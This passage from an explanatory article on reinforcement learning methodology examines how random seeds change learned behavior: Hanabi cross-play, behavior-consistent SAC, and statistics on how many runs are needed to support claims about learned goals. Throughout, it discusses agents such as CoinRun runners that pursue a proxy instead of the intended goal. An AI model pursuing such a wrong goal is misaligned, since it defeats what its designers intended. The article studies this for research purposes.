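Even when every run reaches the same policy, that policy may not be the best one that treats equivalent options alike. Suppose that matching on A or on B pays 3, matching on C pays 2, and a mismatch pays nothing. A high entropy coefficient leads both players to favor A and B equally. They then match half the time and earn 1.5 on average, although always picking C would earn 2. Other-Play would find C because it compares these two averages directly.

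### Memory and the critic's influence

Recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, did much better with new partners than feedforward networks, which received only the latest observation and the partner's last action. Forkel and Foerster suggest that agents without memory struggle to work out what a partner is trying to convey.

The second setting, λ, controls how much PPO relies on its critic when it calculates an action's advantage. At λ = 0, the calculation uses the next reward and the critic's estimate of the rewards after that. At λ = 1, it uses the rewards the agent received until the end of the episode. A critic that happens to overrate one of two equivalent conventions could push the actor toward it, so relying less on the critic should help cross-play. Each cell below gives self-play and then cross-play for four seeds of two-player agents.

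| λ | Entropy coefficient 0.01 | Entropy coefficient 0.05 | Entropy coefficient 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.75 / 18.04 | 22.45 / 20.09 | 22.12 / 20.99 |
| 0.5 | 24.43 / 5.58 | 24.43 / 7.94 | 24.16 / 22.13 |
| 0.8 | 24.41 / 14.36 | 24.51 / 16.18 | 24.35 / 24.32 |
| 0.9 | 24.18 / 22.78 | 24.47 / 24.48 | 24.14 / 24.13 |
| 0.95 | 24.16 / 22.59 | 24.31 / 24.23 | 14.99 / 14.99 |
| 1 | 23.52 / 23.14 | 14.96 / 14.96 | 10.07 / 10.07 |

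Despite the paper's title, entropy regularization alone isn't enough for high cross-play scores, since a coefficient of 0.05 with λ = 0.5 gives only 7.94. The critic's bias can't be the whole explanation either. If it were, cross-play would be worst at λ = 0, where the agents depend on the critic most.

Four seeds are also few for such variable scores. Two-player agents with a coefficient of 0.01 appear in both tables, apparently with the same settings, since the experiments used λ = 0.9 unless stated otherwise. Their average cross-play score is 15.45 in one table and 22.78 in the other. Four seeds form only six distinct pairs, so one unusual agent affects half of them. The result at 0.05 is more reliable because agents trained with different coefficients also cooperated well once the coefficients were high enough. Training one two-player agent took more than 40 hours on a GPU, so larger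 samples would require a lot of compute.

Some methods that nearly close the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi, including PPO with high entropy, still leave a gap in Yokai, a newer cooperative card game. Wolski and colleagues used Yokai to test whether changing the seed is a fair substitute for having separate teams write their own code. They trained Other-Play agents in 22 variants of one program, with eight seeds each, and discarded the 11 variants that did badly in self-play. Among the rest, partners from the same variant averaged 4.89 points and partners from different variants averaged 4.85. Code details therefore added little to the differences between seeds, at least among variants of one program that all trained successfully. In one variant, three of the eight seeds produced noticeably weaker agents, which a smaller sample could have missed or exaggerated.

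### Similar behavior as a training objective

Cross-play detects differences only if they disrupt teamwork. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare the policies of single agents directly and try to make them more alike. They define the behavioral consistency of an algorithm as

V = average over pairs of runs i, j and states s of D(πᵢ(·|s), πⱼ(·|s)),

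where D is a distance between two policies' action probabilities in state s. A lower V means more similar behavior. The states come from test episodes of the algorithm's own trained agents. An algorithm that ignored its training and always produced the same policy would have a V of zero, so the definition only makes sense alongside a requirement for high return.

D measures how much two policies differ, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average of log(p/q) over actions drawn from p, where p and q are the two policies' probabilities. The result depends on which policy comes first, so D averages both directions. The agents control simulated bodies and draw each action from a normal distribution. If two of these distributions have the same standard deviation σ and their means are d apart, the divergence is d²/(2σ²). With d = 0.5, it is 12.5 for σ = 0.1 but only 0.5 for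 σ = 0.5. Agents can therefore score as more similar just because they act more randomly.

In SAC, the weight of the entropy bonus, called the temperature, plays the same role as PPO's entropy coefficient. In the idealized form of SAC, an action's probability is proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is its estimated value and α is the temperature. Suppose that two runs' estimates in some state differ by at most Δ. The exponents then differ by at most Δ/α, and the constants that make the probabilities sum to one differ by at most a factor of e^(Δ/α), so the KL divergence between the two runs' policies in that state is at most 2Δ/α. For example, if the estimates differ by up to 1, a temperature of 10 keeps the divergence to at most 0.2.

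A run has no access to another run's estimates, so Hussing and colleagues instead use the disagreement between the two critics that SAC trains. Their algorithm, Q-value Expectile Disagreement (QED), samples eight actions in each state, measures how much the critics' estimates for them differ, and raises the temperature where the difference is large. The temperature falls as the critics converge. A constant k sets the strength of the effect, with smaller values enforcing more similarity.

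The theorem assumes that both runs use the same temperature, but in practice each run calculates its own. The two critics also learn from the same experience, while separate runs collect different experience. The researchers found that early disagreement between the critics on a task predicted how far value estimates differed across seeds (R² = 0.77), which supports using the two critics as a substitute for separate runs.

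The researchers tested QED on 18 control tasks with ten seeds each, using two versions of SAC. In both, it reduced the distance between runs by about two orders of magnitude, and with a well-chosen k the return did not fall. At the strongest settings, the more stable version lost roughly 5 percent of its return and the other more than 10 percent, partly because the agents learned more slowly. QED also reduced the variation in return between runs by up to 50 percent in the more stable version, but not in the other, where individual runs sometimes failed to learn. A fixed high temperature also made the agents similar, but it lowered return more than QED did. On tasks with many joints, the distance between runs often remained too large, in the researchers' view, for the agents to behave similarly over many steps.

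Greater randomness does not seem to explain the whole effect, because the distance between agents' actions in 100-step episodes also fell. On a running task, three ordinary agents started with a small hop, a walk and a medium hop, while three QED agents all started with the same wide jump.

However, V measures similarity only in states that the trained agents visit. Hussing and colleagues chose this deliberately and note that policies can agree along their usual paths while differing elsewhere. The distance between a CoinRun agent that looks for the coin and one that runs to the wall could therefore be near zero, unless researchers calculate it in levels where the two behave differently.

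### Shared conventions and shared goals

Hanabi agents from different runs pursue the same goal, a high team score, but use different conventions to reach it. An agent that scores 2 points with a new partner, because the partner misreads its hints, scores about 24 again with a partner that knows its conventions. The maze agents with different preferences act alone, so miscommunication can't explain why one goes to the line and another to the gem in the same maze. A low cross-play score shows that runs have diverged, but it is not evidence that they learned different goals.

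Seeds can agree on a behavior that isn't the intended one, as the CoinRun agents showed. With an entropy coefficient of 0.10 and λ = 1, the Hanabi agents are perfectly compatible but score only 10.07. A higher entropy coefficient helps runs agree on how to treat interchangeable options, such as the colors in Hanabi, but the coin and the wall in CoinRun are not interchangeable. Even if a higher coefficient led every CoinRun agent to the same policy, that policy could still be to run to the wall.

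The entropy bonus also acts only on situations that occur in training. Maze agents that rely on different color channels may behave identically during training and differ only when they first meet a green line. Neither the Hanabi experiments nor the control tasks tested agents on unfamiliar objects, so they don't show whether more entropy would make agents' preferences among such objects more alike.

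## What a study with few seeds can say about learned goals

Some kinds of claims about learned goals take far more training runs to support than others. In the table, a procedure is a fixed combination of code, settings, reward and training environment.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The procedure can produce a wrong goal | One agent, tested thoroughly |
| It usually does | At least five runs, if they all agree |
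| It does so in a given share of runs | Dozens to hundreds of runs |
| It does so less often than another procedure | Enough runs of both to detect the difference |

### One agent can show that a wrong goal is possible

One CoinRun agent is enough to show that PPO can produce an agent that runs past the coin. But researchers have to show that the agent still plays competently in the changed levels, that it could have reached the intended object, and that it reaches the other one more often than it would by accident. More test episodes help show this. Langosco and colleagues recorded 102 episodes of one agent with a yellow gem and a red line, which put its preference for the gem between about 82 and 94 percent.

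*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) makes a claim of this limited kind. Mendi and Bent trained a language model to write out its reasoning and then decide whether to speak or stay silent in a group conversation. In a single run that penalized missed opportunities to speak, the model missed 15.8 percent of them, compared with 57.9 percent for the original model, but it now also spoke in 79 percent of the moments when it should have stayed silent. It still wrote out its reasoning. Mendi and Bent conclude only that a model can change in this way while continuing to do so, and they don't estimate how often the same reward would have this effect.

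Verma (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide to training language models. One run can be enough to measure a property of a particular system, such as its speed over many inputs, but it can't show that a method is stable across runs. Verma withdrew his earlier finding that a compressed number format caused no loss of quality, because the finding came from a single seed.

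### When every seed agrees

Suppose that a share p of all seeds would produce an agent that runs past the coin. The chance that n independent runs all do so is pⁿ. If all n agents do run past the coin, very small values of p become implausible. The usual 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which such agreement would happen only 5 percent of the time. Solving pⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/n).

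| Runs, all in agreement | Lower bound on the share | Chance of agreement if seeds split evenly | Chance of missing a goal that 10% of runs learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 25% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 6% | 59% |
| 10 | 74% | 0.2% | 35% |
| 20 | 86% | Under 0.001% | 12% |
| 100 | 97% | Practically zero | 0.003% |

Agreement among three seeds is compatible with a training procedure that produces the behavior in only 37 percent of runs. If half of all seeds led to the gem and half to the line, three agents would agree a quarter of the time, since they could all choose the gem or all choose the line (2 × 0.5³).

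If "usually" means in more than half of runs, a study needs at least five runs, all with the same result, to show that training usually produces a behavior. It needs eight runs if one is an exception and eleven if two are. Langosco and colleagues don't state how many seeds they used. If they used three, their results would not establish that most seeds produce the behavior. Shah and colleagues' ten CoinRun agents probably all ignored the coin. If so, at least 74 percent of seeds would produce agents that ignore the coin in their version of the experiment.

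These bounds apply only if the researchers did not choose which seeds to report. They also cover only new runs of the same procedure, so ten seeds with the same result don't show what would happen with a different network or set of objects.

Rare behavior takes far more runs to find. If one run in 512 produces a certain kind of agent, as may be the case for the most unusual agent in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's largest batch, a study with ten seeds has a 2 percent chance of including one. A 95 percent chance requires about 1,530 runs, the value of n for which (511/512)ⁿ = 0.05. This figure is uncertain because it relies on a single case. One agent in 512 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 2,900 to 1 in 91. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also noticed this agent by searching through many measurements, so a fresh batch would be a fairer test of how common it is.

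### Estimating the share of runs

When some runs show a behavior and others don't, the Wilson interval gives a range for the true share. If p̂ is the observed share among n runs, the 95 percent interval is

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If seven of ten agents go to the gem, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of seeds that produce gem-seekers runs from 40 to 89 percent, so the study can't show whether most seeds do. With 70 of 100 agents, the interval runs from 60 to 78 percent. If the true share is 50 percent, estimating it to within 5 percentage points takes about 380 runs.

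The simpler textbook formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails when all the runs agree, because it gives an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval avoids this. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) uses it to report how many of 50 seeds learned a certain behavior. When all 50 did, the interval was 92.9 to 100 percent, and when none did, 0 to 7.1 percent.

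With only a few runs, the lower limit of the Wilson interval can be too high. For three out of three, it is 44 percent, while the exact two-sided calculation, 0.025^(1/3), gives 29 percent. For 50 out of 50, the two methods give almost the same lower limit.

### More episodes cannot replace more seeds

Each trained agent has its own true preference, such as how often it would reach the gem first over endlessly many test episodes. Let p be the average of these preferences over all seeds and τ² their variance. A study that trains n agents and tests each in m episodes estimates p with a variance of

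τ²/n + w/(nm),

where w is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) over the agents' true preferences pᵢ. The first part comes from differences between agents, and the second from chance within the test episodes. More episodes shrink only the second part.

Suppose half of all seeds produce agents that choose the gem 90 percent of the time, and the other half produce agents that choose it 10 percent of the time. Then p is 0.5, τ² is 0.16 and w is 0.09.

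| Agents | Episodes per agent | Total episodes | Standard error of the average preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 100 | 20.2 points |
| 4 | 2,500 | 10,000 | 20.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 9.4 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 4.0 points |

Testing four agents a hundred times longer improves the estimate by a fifth of a point. One episode from each of 100 agents gives a far better average than 10,000 episodes from four agents. Treating those 10,000 episodes as independent, a mistake called pseudoreplication, would give a standard error of 0.5 points, which is 40 times too small.

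Testing each agent in a single episode would still be a bad design, because it wouldn't reveal what any one agent prefers. If a training run takes as much computing time as c episodes, testing each agent in about √(cw/τ²) episodes gives the most precise average for a fixed amount of computing time. With a 40-minute run and an invented figure of a tenth of a second per episode, c is 24,000 and the best number is about 116. Beyond that, it is better to use the computing time for new runs.

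Test levels also add variation. *Memory or a Clock?*, which trained small agents to find a ball on a grid, adds two terms to the formula, one for maps that are hard for every agent and one for maps that suit some agents better than others. Training more agents doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the first term. That uncertainty cancels out when two methods are compared on the same maps, but not when researchers want to predict results on new ones.

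Sorting agents into two categories can make the noise worse. In the same study, a task counted as learned if the success rate passed a threshold, usually 75 percent, in two consecutive tests of 32 episodes. Replaying the saved agents showed that 76 percent of the variance in this classification between seeds came from chance in the test episodes. Detecting a 10-point difference between two networks would take about ten pairs of runs using the final success rate but about a hundred using the classification. A study that counts "gem-seekers" and "line-seekers" should therefore test each agent long enough to classify it reliably, and should also publish the underlying preferences.

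### An average preference of 50 percent

In this invented example, two procedures each produce ten agents, and every agent plays 100 test episodes. The numbers show how often each agent reached the gem first.

| Procedure | Episodes in which each agent chose the gem | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45, 57, 50, 43, 52, 58, 46, 54, 49, 46 | 50 | 5.2 |
| B | 8, 91, 12, 88, 93, 9, 11, 90, 87, 11 | 50 | 42.0 |

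Even if every agent had a true preference of exactly 50 percent, chance would produce a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, since √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05. Agents trained with Procedure A vary no more than that. Procedure B produces two opposed groups, so a designer who trains one agent with it will get a strong preference in one direction or the other.

The agents from procedure A may not be indifferent either. An agent that always goes to the closer object would also choose the gem about half the time, although its choice in each level would be completely predictable. Researchers can detect this by replaying each level several times and recording the agent's distance to each object. Distance influenced the choices of the maze agent that Mini and colleagues studied.

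Pooling test episodes can hide large differences between seeds, as an experiment by Corazza and colleagues shows. In one of their environments, an agent treats a patient's symptoms in a small grid world. If it visits certain sites in the right order, returning once to the first of them, the illness changes permanently and the symptoms start to decline. Agents trained with a basic algorithm that has no memory triggered this change in 42.2 percent of all test episodes. But 25 of the 50 agents triggered it in more than half of their episodes, while 16 triggered it in 15 percent or fewer.

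They also found that an agent's category can depend on when training stops. Agents trained with another algorithm, a version of DQN that sees the last four observations, triggered the change in 65.9 percent of episodes at the end of training. During the last 20 of 501 tests, the rate for 39 of these 50 agents fell at least once from 90 percent or more to 20 percent or less. A single test at the end of training could put such an agent in either group.

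### Comparing two training methods

To claim that one method produces wrong goals less often than another, a study has to account for how much the results of both vary between seeds. Henderson and colleagues (2017) suggested a power analysis, which calculates how many runs a study needs to detect a difference of a given size, and declined to recommend a fixed number. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) works out such calculations for reinforcement learning.

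Verma gives the standard formula. To detect a true difference Δ with a significance level of 5 percent and an 80 percent chance of success, each method needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ²/Δ²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same method. In Verma's language-model experiments, σ was about 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points then requires 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points requires 44, and a gain of 2 points requires about 100. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or between test questions, as σ, because neither measures how much a new run would differ.

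Preferences can vary far more than this. In the invented case where agents choose the gem either 90 or 10 percent of the time, σ is 40 points, and detecting a 10-point change in the average preference takes about 250 runs per method. Counting the agents with a wrong goal, instead of averaging preferences, can also take many runs. Showing that a new method reduces their share from 50 to 30 percent takes about 90 runs per method, and showing a reduction from 50 to 10 percent takes about 17.

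With three runs per method, some tests can't produce a significant result. A permutation test compares the observed division of the results with all the possible ones. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so even if every run of one method beats every run of the other, the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per method, it can be as low as 0.03. A t-test can give a smaller value with three runs, but only by assuming a roughly normal distribution. If the agents fall into two opposed groups, the distribution is far from normal, and Colas and colleagues warn that departures from such assumptions can make the estimated error rates wrong.

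Abdel Sadek and colleagues used three seeds per setting in their dish mazes, so no single comparison is strong evidence that the regret-based methods prevent wrong goals. The combined evidence is stronger, because similar advantages appear at several shares of distinguishing levels and in other environments tested with more seeds.

The formula requires an estimate of σ, which usually comes from a pilot. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests a pilot of about ten seeds. With ten normally distributed results, the true σ could be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate. If the formula gives 30 runs, the right number could therefore be anywhere from 14 to 100, so it's sensible to plan for more than 30.

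Using the same seeds for both methods can reduce the number of runs needed to compare them. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) explains that this helps if seeds that give good results with one method also tend to give good results with the other. If the results are uncorrelated, pairing doesn't help. Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between agents that shared their initial weights and early experience, so pairing initial weights may not help much. Sharing the training levels could help more if some sets of levels favor one goal under both methods.

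### An effect that changed sign

Mendi and Bent show what can go wrong when researchers compare methods with one run each. In their main experiment, they trained the conversation model with two rewards. The first rewarded correct decisions, and the second added a bonus if cutting the model's reasoning short changed a correct decision. They hoped the bonus would make the model rely more on its reasoning.

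To measure this reliance, they replaced the reasoning with meaningless filler of the same length and, in a separate test, kept only the first half of the reasoning. If the content matters, keeping half should change fewer decisions than using filler. For the original model, filler changed 40.3 percent of decisions and keeping half the reasoning changed 27.7 percent, a gap of 12.6 points. They then trained three models with each reward, varying only the seed within each set of three.

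| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +4.6 | −7.0 | +11.0 | +2.9 |
| With bonus for reliance on reasoning | +8.0 | +11.0 | +6.3 | +8.4 |

For the first reward, the gap changed sign between seeds. Each of the three results was statistically significant when tested over conversations (p = 0.02, p = 0.0015 and p < 0.000001). These results are correct for the three models, but a researcher with only the second model would have concluded that training with this reward made the first half of the reasoning worse than filler.

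The bonus seems to help by 5.6 points on average, but the runs vary so much that the difference has a standard error of about 5.5. A team that trained only one model with each reward could have gotten any of nine pairs of results. The bonus does better in six of them, does worse in two and ties in one. Mendi and Bent conclude that the training run, not the test conversation, is the right unit for comparing rewards.

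They fine-tuned one existing language model, and reliance on reasoning isn't a goal, but the same statistical problem applies to maze agents. Testing two agents on a thousand levels can show that one prefers the gem and the other the line, but not whether the training method or the seed caused the difference.

### Designing a study of learned goals

Researchers should choose the seeds and the analysis before seeing any results. The 60-run experiment in *Memory or a Clock?* used a list of seeds fixed in advance. Interrupted runs restarted with the same seed, so an inconvenient seed could not be replaced. A later experiment in the same study kept 64 test maps sealed until the analysis plan was final.

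The results should show every run, as Corazza and colleagues do with one dot per seed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also plot each agent's preference against its capability, and Brown and Young record how often an agent reaches neither object. If 20 runs produce 12 agents that pursue the proxy, four that pursue the intended goal and four that get stuck, then 60 percent of all agents have a wrong goal, but 75 percent of capable agents do. The first figure is an estimate of how likely a new run is to produce an agent with a wrong goal, while the second covers only agents that would pass a basic test of competence.

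A study should test several kinds of distribution shift, because agents may behave alike under one and differently under another. Ramanauskas and Şimşek's first 100 agents behaved differently from one another only when the red line became green. Testing more shifts also raises the chance of finding a misleading pattern by accident, so researchers should repeat a surprising result with new seeds before they rely on it.

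Initial weights and training levels should have separate seeds. Running every combination of ten weight seeds and ten level seeds helps separate their effects, but it is a poor way to estimate how common a goal is. If the initial weights alone determined the goal, the 100 runs would contain only ten independent cases. The average preference in the example with two opposed groups would then have a standard error of 12.6 points, compared with 4 points for 100 runs that each have their own weight seed. Some combinations also need a second run with different sampled actions, to separate the interaction of weights and levels from other randomness.

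When a study covers many training conditions, even a second seed for each is valuable. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026), a study of small language models, tested 16 combinations of design choices. With one run per combination, the researchers had to estimate the noise from the spread of the effects themselves, assuming that most design choices did nothing. This put the uncertainty of an effect at 0.0102. Repeated runs had a standard deviation of 0.0036, which implies an uncertainty of only about 0.0018 for the same single-run design. The estimate made without repeated runs therefore overstated the uncertainty more than fivefold.

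The same approach could improve Brown and Young's maze experiment, which had one agent per training history. If they trained a second agent for each of the 12 starting objects, half the squared difference between the two agents, averaged over the 12 pairs, would estimate the variance between runs. They could then judge whether the red-cross and blue-cross agents differ by more than the seed alone would produce.

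### What enough runs would cost

A hundred agents would take 4,000 GPU hours in the original mazes, at about 40 hours per agent, or more than five months on a single GPU. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes, at 40 GPU minutes per agent, they would take less than three days. The 1,530 runs needed for a good chance of finding a 1-in-512 agent would take about six weeks on one GPU in the simplified mazes and seven years in the original ones. Smaller environments need even less compute. The 60 runs in *Memory or a Clock?*, including the repeated tests, took about 6.5 hours on a laptop without a GPU.

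Results from simple environments that take little compute may not hold in richer ones. Ramanauskas and Şimşek raise this concern about their own mazes, and they expect more complex agents that rely on vision to show a real preference between color and shape. A precise estimate from 500 simple agents could therefore apply only to the simple maze.

There is also some evidence in favor of the simplified maze. The first agent trained in it chose the gem over the red line, as agents had in the original mazes. Runs in the simplified maze also showed that agents can agree in one test and split in another. Researchers can check for this in a compute-intensive environment without hundreds of runs, because one competent agent with a different goal disproves the claim that every seed leads to the same goal. If the simplified maze predicts an even split, five compute-intensive runs would have a 94 percent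 chance of including both kinds of agent. A sensible plan is therefore to use many runs in the simplified maze to find the tests that divide agents, then a few compute-intensive runs to see whether the division appears there too. If all five agents from the compute-intensive runs agree, an even split becomes doubtful, but a minority of up to 45 percent is still possible.

### A large model trained once

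Developers of the largest AI models can't train a hundred copies to compare their goals. For a model trained once, n is 1, and the lower bound 0.05^(1/n) is 5 percent. If the model shows a certain behavior, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that at least 5 percent of training runs would produce it.

This matters little to people who use that particular model. They will never use the versions that other seeds would have produced, so they need to know how this one behaves in situations its developers haven't tried. Testing it on more episodes and more kinds of distribution shift is the right way to find out, as it is for a single CoinRun agent.

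The seed matters again when a developer trains a replacement model, because test results for the old model don't automatically apply to the new one, even if the procedure is unchanged. It also matters when researchers attribute a behavior to the reward or the training data. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that such an explanation may hold for one trained model and fail for another that differs only in its seed.

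Repeating only the last stage of training is often feasible. One of Mendi and Bent's runs took two to three hours on a single GPU, so 30 runs would take 60 to 90 hours. But all 30 models would start from the same pretrained network. If that network already favors a wrong goal, they might all inherit it, and their agreement would show only that the last stage doesn't remove it.

Developers can also train many small models with a similar procedure. If all ten small models pursue the intended goal, up to 26 percent of further small runs could still fail to pursue it, and the large model may behave differently from all of them. If the failure rate were the same at both sizes, it would also be the chance that the one large model fails, and in that case a good average over other seeds would not help the model's users.
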